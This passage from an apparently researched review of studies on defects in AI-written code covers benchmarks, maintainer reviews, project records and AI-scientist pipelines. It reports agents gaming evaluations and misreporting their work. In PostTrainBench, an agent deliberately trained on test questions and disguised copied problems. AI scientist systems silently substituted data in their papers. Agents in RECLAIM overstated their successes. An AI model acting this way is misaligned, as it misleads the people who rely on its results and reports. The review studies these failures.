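| GPT-5.6 Sol | Baseline | 33 | 140 | 39 |
| | Proactive prompt | 37 | 108 | 67 |
| | Self-review | 64 | 97 | 51 |
| | Both | 63 | 80 | 69 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Baseline | 47 | 113 | 52 |
| | Proactive prompt | 52 | 91 | 69 |
| | Self-review | 67 | 69 | 76 |
| | Both | 75 | 61 | 76 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Baseline | 85 | 91 | 36 |
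| | Proactive prompt | 117 | 66 | 29 |
| | Self-review | 91 | 82 | 39 |
| | Both | 122 | 60 | 30 |

Self-review helped Claude Opus 5 the most. It added 24 solutions without the later defect, but the model also failed the stated task 20 more times. For GPT-5.6 Sol the exchange was worse, with 12 gained and 31 lost, and the proactive prompt worked much better. Sonnet 5 gained almost nothing from self-review, and the proactive prompt made it worse on both counts. (The paper's introduction credits the prompt with Opus 5's gain of 11.3 percentage points and says that review tools didn't help. Its results table, which the figures here follow, attributes that gain to self-review.)

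Opus 5 failed one task this way in aiohttp, a Python library for web connections. The original change fixed an error in which a cancelled request released its connection too early, but it did not properly distinguish between releasing a connection for reuse and closing it. Opus 5 normally made the same mistake. With the proactive prompt, it distinguished the two but also changed some cleanup code unnecessarily, and the tests for the original task then failed.

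Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how soon someone would notice each kind of failure. A developer who asked for a feature will probably try it and notice if it doesn't work, whereas the later defects in this benchmark typically took months to find and fix. Opus 5's self-review therefore looks worthwhile. After it, 69 solutions worked as requested but contained the later defect, down from 113.

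Zhao and colleagues got similarly mixed results in an earlier experiment, in which agents tried to make code faster. On 43 tasks involving GPU code, three models often sped up a routine when it ran alone without speeding up the training program that used it. Asking the agent after each improvement whether it was exploiting the score cut the share of such cases from 78.5% to 59.1%, but on ten algorithm problems the same question raised the share from 44.1% to 64.8%.

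### What Foresight-SWE can't measure

Foresight-SWE includes only tasks where the human author introduced the defect, so human authors would score zero on the measure that produced the 14.8% figure. The figure therefore doesn't show how agents compare with people. A fair comparison would also need tasks that the human author got right, to count how often agents introduce defects there.

The three-quarters figure doesn't show how often working AI-written changes in general contain a serious defect, because the benchmark is based on defects that an author and usually a reviewer had already missed. On the other hand, the tests check for only one known defect per task, so a solution that passes may contain others. The benchmark also leaves out defects that nobody has found, which are probably more subtle, and it doesn't penalize an agent for adding unnecessary checks.

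A few of the pairs may be wrong. A co-author who had not helped build the benchmark checked a tenth of the tasks and agreed in 90.9% of cases that the second pull request fixed a bug from the first. The rest were debatable. Errors at this rate would not change the main result much.

### Security flaws behind passing tests

Ordinary tests are especially likely to miss security flaws, because running a program on harmless input reveals little about what an attacker could do. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) ran seven agent systems on 150 security tasks in Python. Some tasks involved writing a secure version of an insecure program, and others involved repairing a known vulnerability in a real project. From 1,030 recorded runs, the researchers kept the patches that ran and passed the available functional checks. Automated security checks flagged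 252 of these as suspicious, and the researchers confirmed 170 by hand. They call these silent failures, although many are not silent bugs in the sense used here, since the program gives the right result for ordinary input.

In 82 of the 170 cases, the agent left out a protection that the task needed. Often it renamed variables or added a length check around a dangerous function call but left the call in place. In 52 cases, the repair introduced a new weakness, such as a password or signing key written directly into the code.

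The remaining 36 cases had a defence that an attacker could get around. For example, a program that serves files from one folder has to refuse requests for files elsewhere. One agent compared the requested path with the folder's path as plain text, which can let through a file in `/srv/files-private` because its path begins with `/srv/files`. A reviewer who sees that a check exists may well assume that it works. The researchers' estimates of exploitability were also highest, on average, for these cases.

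Several of the agent systems use one copy of the model to plan, another to write the code and a third to review it. In one file-serving task, the planner left out the requirement that the program confine requests to a safe folder. The coder followed the plan, and the reviewer checked that the features were complete and approved the result. In the cases the researchers confirmed, reviewers rarely flagged the flaw.

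The study shows which flaws got past review, but not what share of flaws review caught. If a reviewer catches a flaw and the agent fixes it, the final patch is sound and never enters the set of 170. The proportion of 170 out of 1,030 is also not a general error rate, because the researchers chose later tasks to find more examples of particular failures.

All seven systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the frequencies probably don't apply to current agents, though the pattern of shared mistakes may. On 26 tasks, at least three systems left the same type of weakness in their code, and these tasks account for 107 of the 170 failures. Because the systems used the same model on the same tasks, changing how copies of the model worked together did little to make the systems' errors independent.

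### What maintainers reject

Tests don't cover everything that matters to a project, so some researchers ask its maintainers to review the code. The best-known benchmark for coding agents, SWE-bench Verified, contains 500 reported problems from open-source Python projects. An agent writes a patch, which is then checked with hidden tests based on the original human fix. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three of these projects to review AI-written patches as they would any other pull request. They reviewed 296 patches without being told whether a person or a model had written each one.

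The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which had all been merged years earlier. They accepted only 68%, so METR divided every model's acceptance rate by 0.68. Even after this adjustment, about half of the AI-written patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. The models' scores fell by 24 percentage points on average when maintainers' decisions replaced the automated grader.

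Many of these rejections had nothing to do with wrong results. The maintainers could object that a patch was too long or ignored the project's conventions, that it broke other code, or that it didn't solve the problem. Only the last two count as defects here. Newer models improved partly because their failures shifted from defects to style. Claude Opus 4 passed review only slightly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures concerned style alone.

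This experiment includes human code but doesn't give the ratio $k$ between AI and human defect rates. The human patches had already been through review and revision, while each model had one attempt and no feedback. The maintainers also worked without the automated checks they would normally have. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR notes that better prompting might well fix many of the problems.

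Human judgment is a noisy standard. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* cites an experiment in which 35 professional developers judged 189 patches, with five developers judging each. All five agreed on 118 patches (62%).

### Mistakes in the hidden tests

Hidden tests can reject correct code. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes a task from the original benchmark whose test required a warning with one exact wording. The task description didn't mention a warning, and the project's developers had settled the wording in a discussion that the agent couldn't see. OpenAI had professional developers screen the tasks to remove such cases. OpenAI's later review of coding benchmarks, *Separating signal from noise*, still finds tests that are too strict because they were written to check one particular change rather than every valid solution.

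Hidden tests can fail correct code and pass incorrect code, and 90 patches for Django, a Python framework for building websites, give some idea of how often. All 90 had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests, but 60 failed a stronger set of tests called SWE-ABS. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) reports that closer inspection changed 11 of the SWE-ABS verdicts. Eight of the 60 failing patches were correct. Seven of them had failed because a test required a detail of the official fix, such as the name of a helper function, and one because the test itself was broken. Three of the 30 passing patches were wrong because each mishandled an input that the official fix handles and that no test covered.

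About one in eight of the failures was a false alarm, and one in ten of the passes was for code with a defect. The sample is small and comes from one project, but such error rates matter when two models differ by a few points. They matter less for Foresight-SWE's main result, where the gap between the stated score and the stricter one is 46 points.

The same faults affect the tasks used to train coding agents, because a wrong patch that passes the tests looks like a success. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) identifies 484 such patches in a widely used type of training task, each with a demonstration that it fails. The researchers then wrote 493 new tests, which rejected 264 of the 484. Two families of models both classified another 172 patches as wrong, but nobody could produce an input that proved it.

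Tests that accompany a change can be weaker still. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines merged changes in which coding agents tried to make software faster. Of the 30 the researchers measured, 18 delivered the improvement, while 9 made no significant difference or slowed the program down. The researchers could run the accompanying tests on the old code in 28 cases. In 17 of those, the old code passed too, so the tests gave no evidence that the change had done anything.

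## AI-written code in real software projects

Hidden-test experiments rarely give people and models the same work, so they can't show how the two compare. Real projects contain code from both, and researchers can follow it after the merge by counting events in a project's records, such as bug fixes and reverts (changes that undo earlier ones). On these counts, merged AI-written code has mostly done about as well as human code, and sometimes better. However, AI-written code has drawn more automated warnings and failed more often before the merge. Researchers didn't assign the work at random, so the differences may come from the tasks, the projects or the amount of review.

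### Five coding agents followed for 90 days

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) followed 26,283 merged GitHub pull requests for 90 days each. Five coding agents opened about 23,200 of them, and people opened the remaining 3,000 or so. The authorship labels come from AIDev, a public dataset, and are based on traces the agents leave, such as Devin's account name or a line crediting Claude as co-author.

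To measure maintenance, Kraishan took the file that each pull request changed most and listed every later commit (a saved set of changes) to that file. Churn is the number of these commits per 100 lines in the pull request. Kraishan counted a pull request as reverted if any of these commits had a message that looked like a revert.

| Author | Merged pull requests | Reverted within 90 days | Median lines changed, merged or not |
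|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People | about 3,000 | 11.5% | 52 |
| OpenAI Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% | 63 |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% | 61 |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% | 76 |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% | 96 |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% | 495 |

Only Codex and Devin had revert rates that differed from the human rate by more than chance would easily explain, and they differed in opposite directions. Pooling the agents hides this because Codex supplied three-quarters of their pull requests. The pooled revert rate is about 7.7%, well below the human rate, but the average is 11.0% if each agent counts equally.

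The agents also varied in how often their code contained patterns that suggest a security flaw, such as a password written into the program. Kraishan found at least one such pattern in 1.6% of Cursor's pull requests, 4.6% of human-written pull requests and 9.5% of Claude Code's. Claude Code had the lowest churn, with a median of 0.5 later commits per 100 lines, compared with 5.3 for people. But its pull requests were nearly ten times as long as people's, and the number of later commits hardly differed.

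The revert measure is crude. It would include a commit that undoes some other change to the same file, but exclude a bug fix made through an ordinary change. Developers probably fix subtle errors found weeks later with ordinary changes more often than with reverts.

The human and agent pull requests also came from partly different projects. Kraishan took the human ones from 810 projects where agents were also active, but about 70% of the agents' pull requests came from other projects. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) used the same dataset. By its counts, 71% of the agents' pull requests had a recorded review in projects where the sample included both human and agent pull requests, compared with 26% in other projects. Codex's low revert rate may therefore partly reflect its use in projects where fewer people were looking for faults.

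### Tracing bug fixes to the change that caused them

Another approach traces the lines repaired in a bug fix back to an earlier change, as Patel and colleagues did to build Foresight-SWE. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) applied this to 2,275 merged pull requests by agents and 2,275 by people, from the same Python projects and periods. They divided each project's time with agents into four equal parts. In all four, a smaller share of the agents' pull requests than of the people's had introduced a bug that someone later fixed. The difference was statistically significant only in the last part, where it was still very small.

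The tracing tool makes many mistakes. In an earlier evaluation that they cite, only 39% of the changes it blamed had really caused the bug, and it found 67% of those that had. If the wrong accusations fall equally on both groups, a true ratio $k$ between AI and human defect rates appears in the results as roughly

$$0.39\,k + 0.61.$$

A true ratio of 1.7 would appear as 1.27. Errors of this kind pull the measured ratio towards 1, but they would not make agents look better than people if the agents were actually worse. The result is therefore some evidence that agents are not much worse than people, at least for bugs that people noticed and fixed.

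Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, applied a simpler version of this method to a collection of more than 180 million repositories. For each bug fix by a person, they checked who had made the previous commit to the same file. Claude Code had made it 0.33 times as often as expected from its share of the project's commits. The figure was 0.38 for OpenHands and 0.56 for Aider, two other coding agents.

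These ratios probably make the agents look better than they are. The count excludes fixes that an agent made, and 55% of Claude Code's commits had messages that mentioned fixing something. If developers use Claude Code to repair its own bugs, the count misses those bugs. AI commits are also recent, so people have had less time to find their faults. Khosravani and Mockus compared their method with line-by-line tracing on 357 cases, and the two agreed 99% of the time on whether a person or an AI had made the earlier change. But an AI had made only 1% to 2% of those changes, so only a handful of cases tested whether the method recognizes AI changes.

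The results for reverts were also mixed. Developers reverted Claude Code's commits less often than human commits in the same projects (1.1% against 1.6%), but they reverted OpenHands's commits more often (1.4% against 1.0%).

### Google's production code

As developers work, Google records whether a person or an AI tool wrote each piece of code, so its researchers don't have to infer authorship afterwards. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3.52 million changes from April 2025 to April 2026. It compared quality only for C++, a language common in software that has to run fast.

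AI-written changes failed to build about 1.3 times as often as human-written ones. Sanitizers, tools that watch a running program for memory errors and similar faults, also flagged them about 1.3 times as often. Reviewers opened 1.92 times as many comment threads that the author had to resolve before submitting the code. But after submission, developers reverted AI-written changes about 0.9 times as often as human-written ones. Tran and colleagues conclude that the existing checks and reviewers catch the serious errors. In the break-even formula, a higher $r$ may have offset a higher $k$. The revert rate can't show whether this also holds for subtle errors, because reverts usually follow faults that somebody noticed soon.

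Over the year, processor use grew by 31% for functions written mostly by AI and by 25% for those written mostly by people. Memory use grew by 36% and 25%, respectively. The AI-written code more often copied data where C++ allows the original to be passed, and more often used a hand-written loop where an optimized library function existed. Such code gives the right answer and passes its tests, so the waste appears only in measurements of the running system.

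The Google data combines short completions that developers accept while typing and whole changes written by agents. It also covers several generations of models, so it is weak evidence about any one generation.

### Warnings before and after adoption

Static analysis tools inspect code without running it and warn about suspicious patterns. For *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) ran such tools on the code before and after each of 302,600 commits labelled as AI-written. The share of commits that introduced at least one problem ranged from 7.5% for GitHub Copilot to 14.8% for Gemini. When the researchers checked the latest version of the code, 22.7% of the problems were still there. The study did not include human-written commits for comparison.

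About 89% of these problems were code smells, which make code harder to maintain but aren't bugs. Only about 0.5% of the commits introduced a correctness problem, typically a name that the code used but never defined. In Firecrawl, a tool for collecting text from websites, Devin passed along a value called `cache` that didn't exist, so the function would crash whenever someone called it. The mistake stayed in the project for 42 days.

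The most common smell can hide other bugs. In more than 41,000 places, AI-written code caught every kind of exception instead of only the expected ones. In ArchiveBox, a program for saving web pages, Claude Code wrote:

```python
try:
    with open(json_path) as f:
        data = json.load(f)
except:
    pass
```

If the file is missing or damaged, the program keeps running without reporting an error, which turns a crash into a silent bug. A developer fixed this one within hours.

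Researchers have tested whether AI tools increase the number of warnings by comparing projects before and after they adopt the tools, using similar projects as controls to estimate how much warnings would have changed anyway. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) matched 806 projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, with 1,380 that didn't. Adopters wrote three to five times as many lines in the first month, but this gain was gone after two months. Warnings rose by 30% and code complexity by 41%, and these increases lasted.

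Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, repeated the analysis for coding agents. In 401 projects where an agent was the first visible AI tool, warnings rose by 18% and complexity by 35%, after adjusting for project size. In 117 projects that already used an AI editor, the estimates were 19% and 43%, but the increase in warnings was not statistically significant. Complexity in those projects had begun to rise two months before the agent's first pull request, so something else may have caused part of the increase.

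This design doesn't require a label for every change, which is its main advantage over the other studies. But warnings are only loosely related to defects. At Google, AI-written C++ drew 1.23 times as many efficiency warnings per line as human code, and 0.94 times as many correctness and safety warnings.

### CodeRabbit's comparison

CodeRabbit's *Our new report* (2025) compares 320 pull requests that had an AI co-author with 150 that the company took to be human-only. The company counted 10.83 issues per pull request in the AI group, about 1.7 times the 6.45 in the other group. Logic and correctness issues were 75% more common in the AI group, and readability issues were more than three times as common.

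This is weak evidence about escaped defects. CodeRabbit sells an AI reviewer, and its article ends by recommending the product, so it benefits from a finding that AI-written code needs more review. It also counted problems found in review rather than failures in use. Many of these problems concern naming or formatting, and the article doesn't say how many of the reported issues were real. If the author fixes a defect found in review, it doesn't escape. The ratio of 1.7 could therefore be right for review findings and still be a poor estimate of $k$.

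The figure for logic errors is the most relevant, and it may reflect a real difference. CodeRabbit counted every pull request without a visible sign of AI as human-written, and acknowledges that some may have been written with AI. If those mislabeled pull requests had as many issues as the ones identified as AI-written, the true ratio on CodeRabbit's measure is higher than 1.7.

### What developers believe

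Surveys show that developers use AI tools widely, but don't measure how many defects result. In the 2025 Stack Overflow survey, which Liu and colleagues cite, 84% of professional developers used AI coding tools or planned to. Some developers report that these tools make them ten times as productive. A paper by He and colleagues contrasts such reports with a controlled experiment in which experienced open-source developers worked no faster with AI tools from early 2025, seemingly in part because of overoptimism. If developers can misjudge their own speed, they can presumably also misjudge how many subtle errors they have missed. The same caution applies to the view among Anthropic's staff that Claude's code has reached parity with human code.

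### Which tasks go to AI

Developers choose which tasks to give an agent, and Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that agents most often worked on documentation, dependencies (the outside packages a project uses) and tests. Correcting a manual is very unlikely to break a program, so a low defect rate on such work is weak evidence of how an agent would do on the harder tasks that people kept for themselves. The researchers compared pull requests matched by project and period but not by task.

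*Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (2026) found potential breaking changes, which could stop other code from working, in 11.3% of AI agents' pull requests and 21.2% of people's. People may have done more of the work that requires altering existing functions, which could explain the difference.

An agent's mix of work can differ between its pull requests and the commits it makes directly. Khosravani and Mockus sorted Devin's work by type and found that new features made up 45% of its pull requests but 21% of its direct commits, while bug fixes made up 27% of its pull requests and 46% of its direct commits. A study of pull requests and a study of commits could therefore find different defect rates for the same agent.

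### AI-written code that passes for human

Many AI tools leave no label on their work. Khosravani and Mockus found 850,157 commits by Claude Code in one snapshot, but a search for its account name alone would have found only 3.3% of them. Codex opened more than 814,000 pull requests in the AIDev dataset, yet only 843 commits carried its name, because merging often combines a pull request's commits into one and erases the label. A study that relied on commit labels would therefore count nearly all of Codex's work as human.

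Duma and colleagues checked AIDev's human sample and removed 1,044 pull requests that bots or AI agents had written, leaving 5,574. Kraishan started from the same sample but doesn't describe a similar check. Neither method would catch a developer who used an AI editor without mentioning it.

Mislabelling makes the two groups look more alike. If a share $u$ of the supposedly human code is really AI-written and has the same defect rate as the labelled AI code, the measured ratio is

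$$\frac{k}{1-u+uk}.$$

With $k = 1.7$ and half of the human sample mislabelled, the measured ratio is 1.26. If AI-written code is better, mislabelling also hides part of that advantage. Google's records largely avoid this problem.

### Uneven scrutiny

If reviewers check AI-written code more closely than human-written code, they will catch a larger share of its defects. AI-written code will then seem worse in a count of review findings and better in a count of later failures, even if the two were equally good to begin with. This could explain part of the gap between CodeRabbit's result and the studies of reverts.

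Some evidence suggests that people review AI-generated code more closely. An analysis of 278,790 review conversations, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code. But Duma and colleagues found almost no difference in how often people took part in reviews. In projects with both agent and human authors, people left a visible trace in the review of 30.1% of agents' pull requests and 30.8% of human ones.

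The type of review differed more. Among reviewed pull requests, people alone reviewed 25% of those written by humans and 8% of those written by agents. About a quarter of people's comments on agents' pull requests told an AI tool to do something, such as fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on human pull requests. Counts of comments or review rounds can therefore overstate how closely anyone read the code. They can also understate it, because this data doesn't record a maintainer reading a change and approving it without comment.

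Studies of merged code leave out the changes that maintainers reject. In Kraishan's sample, maintainers merged 76% of people's pull requests, 83% of Codex's and 43% of Copilot's, so Copilot's revert rate covers only the minority of its work that they accepted.

### Larger changes

A longer change has more places for a defect. At Google, the median AI-written C++ change had 89 lines and the median human-written one had 33, so comparing defects per change puts AI at a disadvantage. CodeRabbit's article doesn't give the length of the AI pull requests in its sample, but if they were also 2.7 times as long as the human ones, they would have had about 0.6 times as many issues per line.

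Counting bugs per line can mislead in the opposite direction. If an agent writes 90 lines for a feature that a person would write in 30, and both versions have one bug, the agent's code has a third as many bugs per line, but users meet the same number of bugs. Counting bugs per completed task would be fairest, but none of these studies could do that.

In Mazloomzadeh and colleagues' matched sample, AI agents and people changed about the same number of lines overall. But Claude Code and Devin wrote longer pull requests than people did, and Copilot wrote shorter ones.

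### Defects that nobody has found yet

All measures of later failures depend on somebody noticing the fault. The median defect in Foresight-SWE took 88 days to fix, so a 90-day window like Kraishan's would miss nearly half of such defects.

The share of agents' pull requests that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues linked to a later bug fell between the second and third parts of their study period. They suggest that developers had learned to work with the agents, or that the models had improved. But people had also had less time to find bugs in the later pull requests, which could produce the same decline.

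Comparing human-written and AI-written changes from the same months removes this bias only if people discover defects in both equally fast, and they may not. The author of a function often notices a wrong result because they remember what the code should do, but with AI-written code, there may be nobody who remembers. This would affect silent bugs most, and none of these studies counts them separately from bugs that cause a crash.

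## Experiments with AI-written machine learning pipelines

Records from real projects show only the bugs that somebody noticed. In an experiment, researchers can look for silent bugs directly by building a task whose right answer they know. A machine learning pipeline is the code that prepares data, trains a model and measures the result. In the experiments covered here, pipelines written by AI agents produced a wrong or misleading result more often than they crashed. It is still unclear whether people would have done better.

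### How test data inflates a score

Programmers usually divide their data into three parts. They train versions of a model on the training set, compare them on the validation set, and measure the chosen version once on the test set. Using the test set any earlier tends to make the final score too high.

Roth (2026), in *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows*, gives an example that many readers would approve. In simplified form:

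```python
for make_model in [logistic_regression, random_forest]:
    model = make_model().fit(train_inputs, train_labels)
    print(score(model, test_inputs, test_labels))
```

The programmer's mistake is reporting the higher of the two scores. No line of the code trains on test data, but each score includes some luck, and choosing the higher one also selects for luck. On 1,000 test examples, the measured accuracy of a model that is right 80% of the time has a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. The highest-scoring of ten such models would score about two points too high if their errors were independent, and less if they tended to fail on the same examples.

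Some kinds of leakage inflate scores much more than others. In a companion study of 2,047 datasets, Roth measured their effect on AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Using the test set repeatedly raised AUC by 0.040, and training on evaluation data raised it by 0.004 to 0.024. Rescaling all the data before splitting it, the standard textbook example of leakage, raised AUC by at most 0.005.

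That last kind is common in agents' work. *SemPipes* (2026) reports that several agent-written pipelines combined the training and test data before rescaling them or filling in missing values, but it gives no rate. It notes that the same practice is common in code from Kaggle, a site for machine learning competitions, where the goal is to do well on one fixed test set. Going by Roth's figures, the practice usually changes the score very little.

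Most benchmarks of AI-written machine learning pipelines don't publish the agents' final code, so outsiders can't check it for leakage. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that the best score on MLE-bench, which uses Kaggle competitions, rose from 17% in October 2024 to 64% in February 2026. Such a score doesn't show whether the pipeline would work on new data.

### A synthetic task for AI scientists

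An AI scientist system uses language models to carry out a whole research project, from the idea through the code and experiments to a written paper. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for four faults: data leakage, a preference for easy benchmarks, misuse of metrics, and selection of results by their test scores. The underlying models are now old; The AI Scientist v2, for example, wrote its code with OpenAI's o3-mini.

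A model might have memorized an existing dataset, so the researchers invented a task. Each example is a row of coloured shapes that a hidden rule accepts or rejects. A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place. The AI scientist has to write and train a program that learns the rule from labelled examples.

To detect leakage, the researchers secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the labels, either in the validation and test sets only or in the training set as well. If 20% of the test labels are wrong, a program that applies the rule perfectly will match only 80% of them. A score well above 80% means that the program learned the wrong labels too, or that the system tested it on different data.

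Neither Agent Laboratory nor The AI Scientist v2 trained on the test data in any of its 20 runs, but both sometimes used only part of the supplied data or generated new data. The AI Scientist v2 did this in five runs, reporting 100% accuracy in three of them and 97.5% in a fourth. Agent Laboratory did it in two runs. One scored 71%, just above the limit of 70%. The other scored 66% on generated data, so checking the score alone would not have revealed the substitution.

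Agent Laboratory's papers mentioned neither substitution, and The AI Scientist v2's papers sometimes omitted theirs. So in seven of 40 runs, the reported accuracy was not for the full benchmark supplied for the task. The code ran without errors and may have computed the accuracy correctly, but on the wrong data.

Seven of Agent Laboratory's runs also scored below 54%, where random guessing would score 50%. A silent bug or an unsuitable method could explain such scores, and the experiment wasn't designed to distinguish the two.

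In the tests of benchmark and metric choice, the systems were careless more often than they cheated. They had to choose four of 20 datasets of varying difficulty. Agent Laboratory showed no preference for easy ones, but in 82% of the runs where it made a choice, it took the first four on the list, however the list was ordered. The AI Scientist v2 spread its choices evenly until the researchers showed it the best existing score on each dataset. The share of its choices from the easiest group then rose from 18% to 47%.

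For the metric test, the researchers defined two equally valid measures of accuracy and arranged the test labels so that results would look better on one than on the other. Neither system consistently reported the more favorable one. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which measure came first in the task. In 16 of 40 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported something other than these two measures, such as the training loss. A team that relied on such a report could be comparing methods on a measure it never asked for.

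### Selecting results by their test scores

Both systems run several versions of an experiment and choose one to develop or report. Luo and colleagues took sets of five versions whose ranking was the same on training, validation and test data. They then reversed the test scores, so that the version with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. After this change, they had the system choose again. A system that ignored test scores would choose the same version as before.

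| Version chosen, share of 200 trials | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Best on training and validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation data | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

This is the mistake in Roth's example, repeated throughout a research project. However, it is weak evidence about the code that models write, because the systems' developers gave the selection step access to the test scores. The reversed scores were also strange, and a careful researcher might well distrust a version that did well in validation but badly on the test, since that can be a sign of a bug.

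### Finding the faults in logs and code

Luo and colleagues also tested whether a language model could detect the four faults. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which contained it, and gave them to Gemini 2.5 Flash with a description of what to look for. When the model had only the finished paper, it was right 51% of the time, about the same as chance. When it also had the logs and code, it was right 74% of the time. Detection of data leakage improved most, with recall rising from 47% to 83% and the share of projects without leakage that the model flagged falling from 56% to 22%.

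These leakage figures may be too favourable for ordinary use. The two systems had not leaked test data themselves, so the researchers inserted the leakage by hand and changed the logs to match. Leakage is also rarer in practice than in this set, where half of the projects have it. If one project in ten had it, the same error rates would give a precision of only about 30%. Newer models may do better, but they would still need the logs and code, because a paper can report 100% accuracy without mentioning that the system made up its own data.

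### Test questions in the training data

Agents have more opportunity to leak data when they have to find it themselves. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a small language model that could continue text but had not learned to follow instructions. Each agent had ten hours on one GPU to raise the model's score on a chosen benchmark. The agent had to find the training data and write the whole pipeline, and the rules forbade training on the benchmark's test questions.

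A language model checked the runs and flagged 23 cases of contamination from five agents. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest overall score, accounted for 12 of them in 84 runs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had none. Many cases look deliberate. In one script, Opus 4.6 labelled training examples as exact copies of test questions. In another case, it added a suffix to the function names to disguise copied problems.

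At least two cases look more like subtle errors. BFCL, a benchmark that tests whether models can call functions correctly, has a subset named "train" that contains the test questions. GPT-5.1 Codex Max often trained on it, seemingly because of the name. Opus 4.6 once used a public collection of coding examples that included problems derived from HumanEval, the benchmark it was preparing for. In both cases, the line of code that loads the data looks normal, so a reviewer would have to inspect the data to find the mistake.

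An attempt to prevent contamination can also leave gaps. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a filter to remove HumanEval problems from its training data. In simplified form:

```python
def is_contaminated(text):
    for name in benchmark_function_names:
        if f"def {name}(" in text.lower():
            return True
    return False
```

The filter catches a problem only if the function has kept its original name. A copy with a new name gets through.

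Some agents use information that nobody thought to forbid. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), one agent read the logs of earlier runs and another agent's unfinished solution through the project's shared version history, so the researchers gave each later run a fresh copy of the project without the version history or test set. An agent can't leak data it doesn't have, so this is more reliable than an instruction not to use it.

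Roth proposes a similar safeguard for ordinary programmers, a software library that stops them from measuring a model on the same test set twice. The library can't detect a column that contains the answer under another name, and Roth has not yet tested whether it reduces errors in practice.

### Implementing methods from papers

A pipeline can also be wrong because it trains or measures something other than the intended method. Researchers test for this by having models implement methods from published papers. The 2025 benchmark ResearchCodeBench has 212 such tasks. The best model solved 37.3% of them, and in 58.6% of the errors the code ran but did the wrong thing, according to *AI for Auto-Research* (2026). The best score on *SciReplicate-Bench* (2025), which has 100 tasks from language-processing papers, was 39%. Both scores are old, and current models would probably do much better.

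*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe et al., 2025) gives agents the harder task of reproducing 20 machine learning papers from scratch, without seeing the original code. A grading model checks whether the code appears to implement each requirement, whether the experiments ran, and whether the results match the paper. In April 2025 the best agent scored 21.0%. For OpenAI's o1, scores on a version that graded only the code only weakly predicted scores on the full benchmark (correlation 0.48), so code that looks complete to a grader may still fail to reproduce a paper's results.

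A more recent benchmark, *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), has 93 tasks from several scientific fields. In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 59%, but it reached 90%, the threshold for a complete reproduction, on only 13 tasks. It scored 73% for modelling, 69% for execution and 53% for validation. All seven models in the comparison did worst on validation. The tasks differ from PaperBench's, so comparing scores on the two benchmarks doesn't directly measure progress.

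Agents have become much better at running code that already exists. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can rerun the code released with a paper. On its hardest tasks, no agent scored above 21% in 2024, but a late-2025 model reached 78%, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*. Princeton HAL now describes the benchmark as solved on its *CORE-Bench Hard* page, after a better agent setup and manual correction of some grading errors.

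*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding et al., 2026) gives the clearest breakdown of crashes and wrong results. Four agents each tried to reproduce one central result from each of 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference, using any materials released with the paper. The best agent succeeded on 41% of the papers that came with code, data and trained weights. For papers without released code, the best rate was 15%. A language model labelled the main outcome of each of the 400 runs.

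| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---:|
| Reproduced the result | 72 |
| Followed the method, but the result was outside the permitted range | 76 |
| Rewrote the method without checking any part against the paper's numbers | 63 |
| Ran the wrong experiment | 46 |
| Measured the wrong released model or other file | 38 |
| Copied a number that came with the released files | 9 |
| Never started, failed to install, or stopped before producing a number | 68 |
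| No label | 28 |

Only 68 of the 300 labelled failures, or 23%, stopped without a result. Most of the others would have given the user a number that looked like an answer. Some of the 76 runs outside the permitted range may have been done correctly, because identical training runs can differ by several points and a paper's own figure can be wrong. Nobody repeated these experiments by hand to check.

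The agents rarely ran out of resources. Failed attempts used only 29% of their computing budget on average. Successful agents that had to rebuild a method typically compared the new part's result with a number in the paper before they spent much computing time on it. This check takes little computation and would catch many silent bugs.

The agents' own reports were a poor substitute for such checks. They reported 128 successes, while the grader confirmed 73. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43 successes but had 10, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported 19 but had 27. The researchers left out models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to save money, so the success rates understate what the best agents can do.

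### Reports that don't match the code

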